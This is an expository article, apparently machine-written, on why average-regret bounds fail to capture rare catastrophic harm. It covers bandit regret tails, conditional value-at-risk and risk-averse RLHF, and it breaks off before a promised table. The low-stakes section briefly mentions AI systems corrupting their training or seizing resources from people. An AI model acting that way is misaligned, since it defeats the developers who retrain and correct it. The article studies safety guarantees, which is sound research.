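# Alternatives to Average Regret for Rare and Catastrophic Harm

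## What an average-regret guarantee promises

Regret measures how well a system performs as it makes a long series of decisions and learns from the results. It is the system's total loss minus the total loss of a reference policy over the same period. A loss is a number that records how bad an outcome was, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Average regret is regret divided by the number of decisions, T.

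The idea of regret comes from statistics and game theory. The statistician Leonard Savage introduced it in 1951 for single decisions, though he disliked the word as "charged with emotion". In 1957 James Hannan extended it to repeated games and designed a method whose expected average regret shrinks towards zero. Much of learning theory since then consists of upper limits, or bounds, on regret. These bounds also appear in arguments about the safety of AI systems that keep learning after deployment. They are reassuring there only if no small set of decisions can do great harm, a condition that is easy to overlook.

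### Online learning

Online learning is the study of learners that must act before they see the data. In each round t the learner makes a choice xₜ, pays a loss ℓₜ(xₜ) and receives some feedback. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, defines regret against a fixed alternative u as

Regret_T(u) = Σ ℓₜ(xₜ) − Σ ℓₜ(u),

where both sums run over rounds 1 to T. The definition includes no assumption about where the losses come from. An adversary who is trying to make the learner fail may choose them.

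A learner is "no-regret" if its average regret against every fixed alternative falls to zero or below as T grows. Despite the name, its total regret may grow forever, as long as it is "sublinear", meaning that it grows more slowly than T. Subconstant regret is a much stronger property that requires the total itself to go to zero.

Orabona's first example is a guessing game. In each round an adversary picks a number between 0 and 1, the learner guesses it, and the loss is the squared error. If the learner always guesses the mean of the numbers so far, its regret over T rounds against the best single guess is at most 4 + 4 ln T, which is about 41 for 10,000 rounds and about 59 for 1,000,000. This strategy of playing whatever would have worked best in the past does not work for every kind of loss. Using linear losses with alternating slopes, an adversary can make the learner lose almost a full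 unit in nearly every round while one fixed choice would have lost nothing, so regret grows in proportion to T.

### What a √T bound means

A standard method that avoids this failure is online gradient descent. After each round the learner moves its choice a small step in the direction that would have reduced the latest loss. If the step goes outside the permitted set of choices, the learner returns to the nearest permitted point. Let D be the greatest distance between two permitted choices, L the steepest slope any loss can have, and η the step size. For convex losses, meaning bowl-shaped or straight ones, Orabona proves that regret is at most

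D²/(2η) + ηL²T/2.

The first term grows as the steps get smaller, because the learner may start far from the best choice and take longer to reach it. The second grows with the step size, because large steps make the learner overreact to each round. The step size η = D/(L√T) balances the two terms and gives a bound of DL√T. No algorithm can improve on this worst-case bound by more than a constant factor.

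Suppose that DL = 1. Over 10,000 decisions, the bound allows a total regret of 100, or 0.01 per decision. Over 1,000,000 decisions, it allows ten times as much total regret, 1,000, even though the allowed average falls to 0.001 per decision.

Because slopes are at most L and distances at most D, the factor DL is also an upper limit on how much worse one choice can be than another in a single round. A √T bound is therefore √T times that limit. If the limit is 1,000 rather than 1, the bound for 10,000 decisions becomes 100,000, or 10 per decision. The bound also does not restrict how the regret is spread over the rounds. A total regret of 100 can come from a hundred losses of 1 or, where losses that large are possible, from a single loss of 100.

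### Bandits and Markov decision processes

In many problems the learner sees only the outcome of the option it chose. This is the bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the example of medical trials, where a doctor chooses a treatment for each patient in turn and never learns how that patient would have done on another. In the basic model, each option, called an arm, gives a random reward between 0 and 1 from its own fixed distribution. The learner has to divide its rounds between trying different arms and using the one that looks best.

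Slivkins defines regret as T times the mean reward of the best arm, minus the sum of the mean rewards of the arms the learner chose. This definition replaces each outcome with the mean for its arm, which removes the luck of the individual draw, so two arms with the same mean count as equally good, however different their worst outcomes are. The total is still random because the learner's choices depend on earlier draws, but most theorems average again by limiting only its expected value.

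A Markov decision process (MDP) adds consequences that last. Each action yields a reward and also changes the state in which the learner takes its next action. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats a bandit as the special case in which the state never changes. For an MDP, Tuynman and Ortner (2022), in *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents*, define regret as T times the best achievable average reward, minus the rewards the learner collects. They state two assumptions that make learning possible:

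- Rewards lie in a bounded range. Without a limit, the learner could miss a single enormous reward and never make up the difference.
- The learner can recover from any one wrong action, because some policy leads from every state to every other state.

The second assumption enters the bound through the diameter of the MDP. The diameter is the average number of steps the quickest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this number is largest. The regret bound for a standard algorithm, UCRL2, is proportional to the diameter times √T. If one state has no way out, the diameter is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. More generally, according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), sublinear regret requires that the learner can recover from its mistakes, and no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret in all environments, because some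 contain traps.

The theory of average regret rules out catastrophe by assumption at the start, where catastrophe means a loss that no later good performance can repair. A reader who sees only the final √T bound may not notice this assumption.

### The low-stakes setting

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made this assumption an explicit condition in 2021. In what he called the low-stakes setting, people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions, so only its average behaviour over long periods matters. He wanted to separate the problem of finding a good training objective from that of ensuring that a system never fails badly even once. If stakes are low, mainly the first problem remains. When the inputs change, the system may behave poorly for a time, but its developers keep collecting data and retraining it, and the total harm during the adjustment stays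 small. This requires that no AI system can corrupt the training process quickly or seize resources from people.

The formal version uses three quantities:

- Uₜ(y) is the expected utility if the system gives output y at step t and an aligned system, one that acts as people intend, makes every later decision.
- ρ is a ceiling on the difference in Uₜ between any two outputs, and so on the harm that one decision can do.
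- k is the retraining delay. Developers can train on all the data up to step t before the system has to make decision t + k.

The target is total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned model would achieve, where O(·) means "up to a constant factor". The product ρk is roughly the most damage the system can do before retraining corrects it.

Suppose the constant is 1, ρ = 1 and k = 10, and each decision puts one unit of value at stake. The permitted shortfall is 1,000 over 10,000 decisions, a tenth of the total at stake. Over 1,000,000 decisions it is 10,000, a hundredth of the total. Suppose instead that the total at stake is 10,000 units and one decision can destroy 1,000 of them. The permitted shortfall over 10,000 decisions is then 1,000,000, a hundred times the total at stake. The bound still holds, but it rules out no possible loss. If one decision can destroy everything, this is true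 for every T, and the bound gets looser as the deployment gets longer.

A shorter feedback delay reduces regret, and for convex losses regret grows more slowly with delay than the target's factor of τ√T suggests. Orabona shows that when feedback arrives τ rounds late, the best possible regret over T decisions grows as √(τT). With a delay of 100 rounds and 10,000 decisions, √(τT) is 1,000, while τ√T is 10,000. Both are still multiplied by the size of the worst single decision.

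Christiano's proof breaks total regret into one comparison per decision and then applies the √T bound for gradient descent, which requires convex losses. A convex curve never falls below its tangent lines, so the slope at the learner's current choice limits how much better any other choice could have been. A neural network's loss is not convex in its internal parameters, so the bound does not directly apply. Christiano acknowledged this and gave a heuristic reason to expect similar behaviour anyway. To the extent that training cannot find the best model, this hurts aligned and unaligned systems alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can reach. The experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with this reasoning.

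This expectation is plausible but unproven, and it changes the reference policy. A system can have little regret against the best learnable model and still do worse than the people it replaced. In theory, the convexity requirement can be dropped entirely. One of Orabona's exercises is to find a randomised algorithm with regret of order √(dT ln T) for non-convex losses, where d is the number of parameters and computation is unlimited. For a network with a billion parameters, and ignoring constants, this bound is smaller than T only after about 24 billion decisions.

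The argument also takes the utilities as given. An overseer, the person or system that judges the AI's actions, has to supply them, perhaps with the help of a training method such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. Christiano did not regard low stakes as safe in themselves. He warned that even if every large change takes thousands of small steps, the situation could deteriorate through steps that people do not understand.

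### Heavy tails and harms that combine

Two conditions defeat the low-stakes argument even when typical decisions look harmless.

A loss is heavy-tailed if its extreme values are likely enough to dominate its mean or variance, or to make either infinite. Suppose the chance of a loss greater than x is 1/x, for every x above 1. Then 1% of losses exceed 100 and 0.01% exceed 10,000. Losses between 10 and 100 contribute as much to the mean as those between 100 and 1,000, and each further tenfold range contributes the same amount, so the mean is infinite. Over 10,000 independent decisions, there is about a 63% chance of at least one loss above 10,000. No finite ρ exists for such a loss. An analyst could set ρ at the largest loss on record, but a longer record would probably contain a larger one.

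Harm is superadditive if several errors together do more harm than the sum of what each would do alone. The research notes *low vs high stakes alignment* give the example of a catastrophe that happens once 100 preconditions are met, each harmless by itself. Someone who assessed each step in isolation would record zero harm 100 times and conclude that the stakes were low. The notes consider counting each precondition as a harm from the start, or classing the case as a high-stakes failure, but do not settle the matter. Either way, an estimate of ρ based on judging decisions one at a time can be far too small.

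### Two policies with the same average

Average regret can conceal a serious difference even without heavy tails or superadditive harm. Consider two policies that each make 10,000 independent decisions.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each loss | 1 | 1,000 |
| Chance of a loss per decision | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Expected number of losses | 100 | 0.1 |
| Expected total loss | 100 | 100 |
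| Chance of at least one loss of 1,000 | 0 | about 9.5% |

The last figure is 1 − 0.99999^10,000. Against a reference policy that loses nothing, both policies have an expected regret of 100, or 0.01 per decision, the same amounts that the √T bound allowed earlier. A bandit learner choosing between arms A and B would have no regret either way, because their means are equal.

Policy A's total falls between 80 and 120 in about 95% of runs. Policy B loses nothing in about 90.5% of runs and at least 1,000 in the rest, so it never loses the expected total of 100.

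A large insurer could treat the two policies as nearly equivalent, because the totals even out over many runs. If a loss of 1,000 is a catastrophe, there are no further runs to even it out, so the 9.5% chance of incurring it is what matters. Over 1,000,000 decisions that chance rises above 99.99%, while the average regret stays at 0.01.

Some alternatives to average regret focus on bad outcomes, either by limiting how far regret can rise above its average or by minimising conditional value-at-risk, the mean loss in the worst fraction α of outcomes. Others cap the total harm over a whole run, or give avoiding catastrophe absolute priority over every other benefit. Others limit the chance that a learner ever suffers an irreparable loss, often by letting it ask a mentor policy what to do.

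## How regret is distributed around its average

A learner's regret varies from run to run because the rewards it happens to see early on affect its later choices. Two learners with the same expected regret can therefore have very different chances of a disastrous run. This can happen even if no single decision does much harm, since a learner that settles on the wrong option repeats a small loss many times.

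Because bandit regret uses mean rewards, each play of an inferior arm adds a fixed amount, the gap between its mean and the best arm's. Total regret is the sum of these gaps over all plays, so it is random only because the number of plays of each arm is random. Risk-averse bandit algorithms change which arm counts as best to account for rare disasters from arms with good means. Research on the distribution of regret keeps the usual definition of regret and examines how likely the total is to be large.

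### The 1/x tail

In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins found the lowest expected regret that a learner can achieve if it has to do well on every problem in a class. This regret grows as the logarithm of the number of decisions, T. The exact amount depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence d(a, b), which measures how much evidence one reward from an arm with mean a gives, on average, against the hypothesis that the mean is b. A learner must play an arm with mean μ₂ about ln T / d(μ₂, μ₁) times to establish that it is worse than the best arm, which has mean μ₁. For normally distributed rewards with variance 1, d is half the squared difference between the means. If the means differ by 0.5, the learner must play the worse arm about 8 ln T times, which over 10,000 decisions is about 74 plays and a regret of 37.

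Fan and Glynn (2023), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, call an algorithm "optimized" if it reaches this minimum. Two well-known examples are:

- KL-UCB, which gives each arm an optimistic estimate of its mean and plays the arm with the highest estimate. An arm's estimate falls towards its average reward as the learner plays it, and creeps up while the learner ignores it.
- Thompson sampling, which plays each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given the rewards so far.

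Fan and Glynn prove that for any optimized algorithm, and for many families of reward distributions,

P(regret > x) ≈ 1/x

for x from any small power of T up to a constant fraction of T. The approximation is on a logarithmic scale, so it leaves out factors that grow more slowly than any power of T. This is the tail of the Cauchy distribution, a standard example of a distribution with no finite mean, cut off at the largest regret that T decisions allow.

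In the example with a gap of 0.5, regret in typical runs follows a bell curve centered on 37, with a standard deviation of about 17. The largest possible regret is 5,000. If the bell curve also described extreme regrets, a regret of 2,500 would be more than 140 standard deviations from the mean and would almost never happen. Under the 1/x law, it happens roughly once in 2,500 runs.

By Markov's inequality, the chance that a non-negative quantity exceeds x is at most its mean divided by x. If mean regret is of order log T, the chance of a regret proportional to T is therefore at most of order (log T)/T. Optimized algorithms come close to this limit, so the tail of their regret distribution is nearly as heavy as their mean regret allows.

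### How a learner abandons its best arm

Large regret usually starts with unluckily low early rewards from the best arm. The learner's estimate for that arm is then too low, so it rarely plays the arm again and collects little evidence that would correct the mistake. About log T low rewards are enough to cause this. The probability of such a streak falls exponentially with its length, so the probability of a streak of about log T rewards falls as a power of T.

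Overrating an inferior arm is much less dangerous. The learner keeps playing that arm, and the new rewards bring the estimate down. For the error to last, the arm's rewards would have to be unusually high over a number of plays proportional to T, and the chance of that falls exponentially in T. Fan and Glynn confirm this by showing that, in runs with large regret, the average rewards of the inferior arms are still close to their true means, so the error must be in the estimate of the best arm.

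Their proof uses a technique called change of measure, which finds the probability of a rare event by comparing the real problem with an imagined one in which the event is normal. With two arms it goes as follows:

1. In the real problem, arm 1 has mean μ₁ and arm 2 has a lower mean, μ₂. In the imagined problem, arm 2 is the same but arm 1 has a mean m that is below μ₂.
2. In the imagined problem the learner is right to prefer arm 2. Because it is optimized, it plays arm 1 only about ln T / d(m, μ₂) times.
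3. The learner sees only rewards. If the real arm 1 happens to give rewards typical of the imagined one during those few plays, the learner behaves in the same way and spends almost the whole run on arm 2.
4. Each play makes this coincidence less likely, by a typical factor of e^(−d(m, μ₁)). Over all the plays, its probability is about T raised to the power −d(m, μ₁)/d(m, μ₂).

The argument works for every m below μ₂, so the m that gives the highest probability sets the lower limit. For normal rewards, the ratio in step 4 is ((μ₁ − m)/(μ₂ − m))². Let μ₁ = 0.5 and μ₂ = 0. If m = −0.5, the ratio is 4 and the probability is about T⁻⁴. If m = −4.5, the ratio is 1.23, and if m = −49.5, it is 1.02. The ratio approaches 1 as m falls, so the probability of abandoning the best arm is close to 1/T, and by Markov's inequality it can't be much larger.

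### What the bad runs add to the mean

These failures add little to expected regret. Over 10,000 decisions with a gap of 0.5, a run that goes wrong from the start has a regret of about 5,000 and a probability of roughly 1 in 10,000, so it adds about 0.5 to an expected regret of 37. Over 1,000,000 decisions, its regret is 500,000 and its probability is roughly 1 in 1,000,000, so it again adds about 0.5, to an expected regret of 55. In general, over T decisions, a failure with regret of order T and probability of order 1/T adds a constant to expected regret, which grows as log T.

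Failed runs do have a marked effect on the averages of higher powers of regret. Runs with regret of order T occur with probability about 1/T, so they add about T^p × 1/T = T^(p−1) to the expected p-th power. Fan and Glynn show that for any p above 1, under the same condition on rewards as the 1/x law, the expected p-th power grows at least roughly as fast as T^(p−1). In the same example with p = 2, the failed runs add about 2,500 over 10,000 decisions, while the square of a typical regret is about 1,400. Over 1,000,000 decisions they add about 250,000, compared with about 3,000. Designing an algorithm to minimise expected regret does not control its expected squared regret.

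Whether a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is acceptable also depends on how many runs there will be. Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, give the example of clinical trials, where a high-regret run could expose many patients to a worse treatment. Across 2,000 independent trials with this failure rate, the chance of at least one high-regret run is about 18%.

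### Which rewards force the 1/x tail

The 1/x law holds only if early rewards can be misleading enough. It can fail when every reward is either 0 or 1. Suppose the best arm pays 1 half the time and the other does so 40% of the time. The most misleading evidence the best arm can produce is an unbroken string of zeros. KL-UCB will neglect an arm for a whole run of 10,000 decisions, in favour of one that pays 40% of the time, only after about 18 zeros in a row. An arm with mean 0.4 would produce 18 zeros in a row with probability 0.6¹⁸, or about 1 in 10,000, but the best arm does so with probability 0.5¹⁸, or about 1 in 260,000. The chance of failure over T decisions is therefore about T^(−1.36) rather than 1/T. Simulations by Fan and Glynn with these two arms agree with that exponent.

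Their general condition, called "discrimination equivalence", holds for a reward family if, for every pair of means μ₁ > μ₂, some choice of m brings the ratio d(m, μ₁)/d(m, μ₂) as close to 1 as desired. Normal distributions meet this condition. So does a family of continuous distributions on the interval from 0 to 1, so limiting the size of each reward does not by itself give protection. Families that put positive probability on their lowest value, as the 0-or-1 arms do, do not meet the condition.

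The tail gets close to 1/x even in those families if the two best arms are nearly tied. With means of 0.5 and 0.49, the exponent in the 0-or-1 example is −1.03. Failures are more likely when the arms are this close, but each wrong choice adds only 0.01 to the regret.

Fan and Glynn's matching upper bounds cover families of distributions determined by a single parameter. Panda and Agrawal extend the analysis to much broader classes, including all distributions on a bounded interval and all distributions with a known limit on a moment such as the mean square. Individual rewards in the second class can be heavy-tailed, which is a separate problem from heavy-tailed regret. Panda and Agrawal study a generalised form of KL-UCB that reaches the minimum expected regret in these classes, and prove that the tail of its regret is no heavier than about 1/x. If a class is discrimination equivalent, this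 upper bound matches Fan and Glynn's lower bound. They prove separately that the match is exact when rewards can take only a finite set of known values.

The bounded and moment-bounded classes are not discrimination equivalent. The condition has to hold for every pair of distributions in a class, and Panda and Agrawal give pairs for which it fails. In one pair, the better arm always gives a reward of exactly 1, so it never has an unlucky streak that could mislead the learner. In another, both arms give only rewards of 0 or 1. Neither can produce a reward of 0.3, for example, so their rewards can mislead the learner only in ways as limited as those in the example above.

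The 1/x tail is therefore avoidable for some problems in these classes, but others come very close to it, such as the nearly tied arms with means of 0.5 and 0.49, which both classes contain. For problems between these extremes, Panda and Agrawal's upper bound may overestimate the tail, and the exact tail is an open question.

### Wrong assumptions about noise, and the cost of more exploration

An optimized algorithm is designed for a certain amount of noise in the rewards, and if the real noise is greater, unlucky streaks are more likely than the design allows for. Fan and Glynn show that when the designer assumes normal rewards with variance σ² and the true variance is σ₀², the chance of regret above x is about x^(−σ²/σ₀²). If the true variance is twice the assumed one, the chance of regret proportional to T is about 1/√T, or roughly 1 in 100 over 10,000 decisions. Expected regret then grows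 at least roughly as √T instead of log T. Even a slight underestimate of the variance makes expected regret grow as a power of T.

Correlation between successive rewards has a similar effect, even when the variance is right. If successive rewards from each arm have a correlation of 0.5, the tail is at least as heavy as x^(−1/3). The chance of failure over 10,000 decisions is then roughly 5%.

More exploration makes the tail lighter. Fan and Glynn modify KL-UCB so that it requires 1 + b times as much evidence before neglecting an arm. A misleading streak then has to be 1 + b times as long, so its probability falls from p to p^(1 + b). The tail becomes x^(−(1+b)) or lighter, and expected regret rises by a factor of 1 + b. In the example with a gap of 0.5, setting b = 1 doubles expected regret over 10,000 decisions from 37 to 74 and cuts the chance of failure from about 1 in 10,000 to about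 1 in 100,000,000. This setting also keeps regret logarithmic if the true variance is up to twice the assumed one.

Fan and Glynn prove that any algorithm with a tail exponent of −(1 + b) on every problem in a class must have expected regret at least 1 + b times the Lai–Robbins minimum. For most purposes that is a small increase in exchange for the added protection, although the chance of failure still falls only as a power of T.

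### Exponentially small tails

A tail can be much lighter if the learner gives up logarithmic regret altogether. Expected regret can be measured in two ways. *Instance-dependent* regret is measured with the arms fixed as T grows, and the best learners keep it to order log T. *Worst-case* regret is measured on the hardest set of arms for each T, and the best achievable order is √T, because the gaps in the hardest sets shrink as T grows.

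Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022) prove in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk* that a policy whose instance-dependent regret grows more slowly than every power of T cannot have an exponentially small regret tail. This result applies to standard UCB, standard Thompson sampling and successive elimination, which plays all remaining arms in turn and drops one when it looks clearly worse than another. They also show that a policy can have such a tail and still achieve worst-case regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. Under their design, the probability of regret proportional to T is at most exp(−C√T) for some constant C. No policy with worst-case regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, can make this probability shrink at a faster rate.

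The design changes only the margin of error around each arm's average reward. After n plays the usual margin is σ√(η ln T / n), where η is a tuning constant. The new one is σ√(ηT ln T) / n, which is larger by a factor of √(T/n). With T = 10,000, σ = 1 and η = 4, the usual margin after 100 plays is 0.61 and the new one is 6.1. The means differ by at most 1, so the learner is very unlikely to discard the best arm at that stage. Later in the run the new margin shrinks faster than the usual one, and the learner starts to favour the arm that looks best.

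The new margin greatly increases regret on easy problems. With a gap of 0.5 and average rewards close to their means, successive elimination with the usual margin drops the worse arm after about 590 plays, for a regret of about 295. With the new margin it takes about 2,430 plays, for a regret of about 1,210. Over 1,000,000 decisions, regret is about 440 with the usual margin and about 14,900 with the new one.

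The benefit also depends on the length of the run. For two arms and 1,000,000 decisions, Simchi-Levi and colleagues' bound puts the new design's chance of a regret of 250,000 or more below 10⁻⁴³, compared with roughly 1 in 250,000 for an optimized algorithm facing a 1/x tail. For 10,000 decisions and a regret of 2,500, however, the bound is greater than 1 and guarantees nothing, although the new design may still do well in short runs.

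Standard bounds that hold "with probability at least 1 − δ" describe a single point of the regret distribution. The designer has to choose δ in advance and build it into the algorithm, and an exponentially small δ pushes regret above order √T. The bound of Simchi-Levi and colleagues instead covers every level of regret with one policy. It is also less sensitive to the assumed variance. If the assumed σ is too low, the constants get worse, but expected regret is still of order √T up to logarithmic factors, and the tail probability still decays exponentially in √T.

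### The trade-off between expected regret and its tail

Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023), in *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, describe the whole range of possible compromises. They classify policies by two exponents, α and β. Worst-case expected regret is of order T^α, with α at least 1/2, and instance-dependent expected regret is of order T^β, with β between 0 and α. This α is unrelated to the level α of conditional value-at-risk.

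The lower bound shows why a lighter tail requires higher expected regret. It compares two problems with two arms each, where the better arm in the first is the worse arm in the second. The chance of large regret on the first problem is at least exp(−C × expected regret on the second), for some constant C. Expected regret on the second problem reflects how often the learner tries an arm that looks bad, and those trials protect it from large regret on the first. If the learner makes about log T such trials, the chance of large regret is at least a negative power of T, whereas with about √T trials it can be as small as exp(−C√T).

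The best achievable tail has the form exp(−E), where E depends on the regret threshold x and on whether the learner knows T in advance. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

- On a fixed problem, E is T^β if the learner knows T and x^β if it does not.
- In the worst case, E is the smaller of that value and x/T^(1−α).

If α = β = 1/2, T = 1,000,000, the threshold x is 250,000 and the learner knows T, then T^β is 1,000 and x/T^(1−α) is 250, so E is 250. With these values of α and β, E is proportional to √T whenever x is a fixed fraction of T, which is the result from 2022. The next table compares this case with three others for the same T and x.

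| α | β | Order of worst-case expected regret | Order of expected regret on a fixed problem | E in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 1,000 | log T | log T, so the tail is a power of T |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1,000 | 32 | 32 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 250 |
| 3/4 | 3/4 | 32,000 | 32,000 | 7,900 |

The second row is an attractive compromise. It has the same order of worst-case regret as the first and an already exponentially small tail, though it does modestly worse on fixed problems. The last row makes sense only if a chance of around exp(−250) is still too high, and few models of the real world are accurate enough for that difference to matter.

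Knowing T helps most with intermediate losses. If β = 1/2 and x = 10,000, then on a fixed problem E is 1,000 for a learner that knows it will make 1,000,000 decisions, and 100 for one that does not. A learner that doesn't know T has to base its caution on the time elapsed so far, so it is less careful early on, when a mistake can begin a long run of losses.

### Markov decision processes

Much less is known about regret tails when actions have lasting effects. *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* (Khodadadian and Moharrami, 2025) gives the first bounds on these tails for standard algorithms in MDPs that consist of repeated episodes. These algorithms add a bonus to the estimated value of actions they have rarely tried. The square of the bonus normally grows with the logarithm of the number of episodes, N. Khodadadian and Moharrami make the square grow with N^α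 instead, where α is a tuning exponent between 0 and 1.

The result is similar to the one for bandits. The upper bound on expected regret grows as N^α, while the chance that the learner's value estimates ever become too pessimistic is at most a multiple of N exp(−2μN^α), where μ is a second tuning constant. Above a baseline level, the tail of regret falls as fast as that of a bell curve up to a threshold, and more slowly after that. These are only upper bounds, so it may be possible to get the same protection with lower expected regret.

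The model also limits how much harm one mistake can do. Every reward lies between 0 and 1, and each episode has a fixed length and starts from the same state. After a bad episode, the learner has lost only the rewards it missed. The bounds do not apply to actions that would make later episodes worse or prevent them.

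## Conditional value-at-risk

Bounds on the regret distribution still score each arm by its mean outcome. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) averages only the worst outcomes instead of all of them, so a policy with rare, large losses can score worse than one with frequent, small losses. Whether the rare losses affect the score this way depends on which losses the designer applies CVaR to.

### From value-at-risk to CVaR

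CVaR grew out of value-at-risk (VaR), a simpler measure that is standard in finance. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues, 2026) defines the VaR of a random loss L at level α as the smallest threshold t for which P(L ≤ t) is at least 1 − α. If the VaR at 5% is 40, then at least 95% of outcomes lose 40 or less. VaR doesn't measure how large the remaining losses are, so they could be 41 or 41 million.

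Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level α is the mean loss in the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 1 it is the ordinary mean, and as α shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst possible loss. Some papers call the worst 5% the 95% level, and papers about rewards average the lowest outcomes instead of the highest.

Suppose a policy loses 100 with probability 2%, 10 with probability 8%, and nothing otherwise. Its VaR at 5% is 10. The worst 5% of outcomes consists of the 2% that lose 100 and another 3% that lose 10, so the CVaR is (0.02 × 100 + 0.03 × 10)/0.05 = 46. *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2015) describes the CVaR in cases like this, where only some of the outcomes that lose exactly the VaR fall in the tail, as a weighted average of the VaR and the mean of the losses above it.

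Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, introduced a formula that makes CVaR much easier to minimise:

CVaR_α(L) = min over b of { b + E[(L − b)₊]/α },

where (L − b)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds b, or zero if it does not. Raising b by one unit adds 1 to the first term and takes about P(L > b)/α off the second. It is worth raising b for as long as the chance of exceeding it is greater than α, so the minimum is at the VaR. In the example, b = 10 gives 10 + (0.02 × 90)/0.05 = 46 again. An optimiser can search for b and for a good policy at the same time, without first working out which outcomes are in the tail. Regret bounds for learners that minimise CVaR rely on the same formula.

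### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called measures with all four "coherent". For losses, the properties are:

- **Monotonicity.** If one loss is at least as large as another in every scenario, its risk is at least as large.
- **Translation.** Adding a fixed amount to a loss adds the same amount to its risk.
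- **Positive homogeneity.** Doubling a loss doubles its risk, and likewise for any other positive factor.
- **Subadditivity.** The risk of two losses together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

Subadditivity reflects the idea that spreading activity over several ventures should not increase its measured risk. CVaR has all four properties, but VaR is not subadditive. Suppose two independent systems each have a 4% chance of losing 1,000. At the 5% level, each has a VaR of zero. The chance that at least one fails is 7.84%, so their combined VaR is 1,000. An organisation that reports VaR could therefore reduce its reported risk to zero by dividing an operation into parts. The CVaR of each system is 800, and their combined CVaR is 1,032, well below the sum of 1,600. Subadditivity applies only when the total loss is the sum of the separate losses, so it does not limit superadditive harm.

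Positive homogeneity is the most doubtful of the four coherence axioms. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, note that under a coherent measure, any multiple of an acceptable position is also acceptable, however large. They call this questionable even in finance, and it is harder to accept where a thousandfold increase turns a setback into a catastrophe.

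CVaR is also sensitive to small changes in the assumed probabilities. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (Shapiro and Li, 2026) proves that an arbitrarily small change to the distribution can move CVaR by any amount, whereas VaR barely changes. For example, adding a one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion raises CVaR at 5% by about 20,000. A measure of catastrophic risk should respond to such a chance, but the score can then depend almost entirely on a probability that nobody has been able to check.

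Two other measures are common. Mean-variance scoring adds a multiple of the variance to the mean loss. It penalises lower-than-expected losses as well as higher ones, so it can violate monotonicity. With a weight of 4 on the variance, an even chance of losing 0 or 1 scores 1.5, worse than a certain loss of 1. The entropic, or exponential, measure is (1/γ) ln E[e^(γL)], where a larger γ means more aversion to risk. Föllmer and Weber show that it is additive for independent losses, so the scores of the individual decisions add up to the score of the whole run. It is not positively homogeneous, and its results depend heavily on γ. For 10,000 decisions under policy B, which has a 0.00001 chance of losing 1,000 per decision, the entropic score is about 172 if γ = 0.001 and about 199,000 if γ = 0.01.

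### Losses rarer than the tail

CVaR has a limitation that matters a great deal for rare harm. Suppose L is never negative and is positive with probability p, where p is at most α. Then

CVaR_α(L) = E[L]/α.

All the positive losses fit inside the worst fraction α, and zeros fill the rest of it. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula gives a short proof:

1. At b = 0, the expression equals E[L]/α.
2. If b is negative, L always exceeds it, and the expression equals E[L]/α + |b|(1/α − 1). This is no lower than the value at b = 0.
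3. If b is positive, the excess (L − b)₊ is at least L − b when L is positive, and is zero otherwise. Its expected value is therefore at least E[L] − pb, and the expression is at least E[L]/α + b(1 − p/α). Since p is at most α, this too is no lower.

Shapiro and Li work out the CVaR of a loss that is either 0 or 1. It rises in proportion to the probability that the loss is 1 until that probability reaches α, and equals 1 from there on.

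CVaR therefore ranks policies that meet this condition exactly as the mean does. Policies A and B both meet it at α = 5%, since their chances of a loss per decision are 1% and 0.001%. Both have a mean loss of 0.01 per decision, so both have a CVaR of 0.01/0.05 = 0.2.

Lowering α helps only once α is below the chance of a loss. At α = 0.1%, A scores 1 and B scores 10. But to tell B apart from a policy that loses 1,000,000 with probability one in 100 million, α would have to be below one in 100,000. A designer would need to observe several hundred thousand decisions to see even a few outcomes from that tail.

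Much of the research on risk-averse learning applies the measure to single decisions. Xu, Haskell and Ye (2018), in *Index-Based Policy for Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandit*, define the best arm as the one whose individual outcomes have the lowest risk. They note that total regret is then no longer the sum of the regrets from each choice. Under their definition with CVaR at 5%, arms A and B would be tied, as they are in an ordinary bandit problem.

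The same issue arises when language models are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fine-tune a model to earn high scores from a reward model trained on people's judgements of earlier responses. Safe RLHF adds a limit on harm, but *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) points out that the limit typically applies to expected cost and so guarantees nothing about the tail. Risk-averse RLHF replaces the average reward for each prompt with the average over the worst fraction α of responses to it. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends this method so that users can choose α after training. In experiments on models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, a single adjustable model performed about as well as separate models trained for each level of risk.

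The objective takes the CVaR over responses to each prompt and then averages over prompts. A harmful response with a probability well below α therefore gets about 1/α times its usual weight, however severe it is. If one prompt in a million reliably produces a disaster, that disaster gets no extra weight, because the CVaR is taken only across responses to the same prompt. The method can still make ordinary bad responses less common, but it gives little protection against failures that are much rarer than α or that occur only with unusual inputs.

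### One decision or a whole run

The result is very different if the designer applies CVaR to the whole-run loss, which is the total loss over a complete period of deployment. The next table gives the whole-run CVaR for 10,000 independent decisions at α = 5%, and adds a policy C with even larger and rarer losses.

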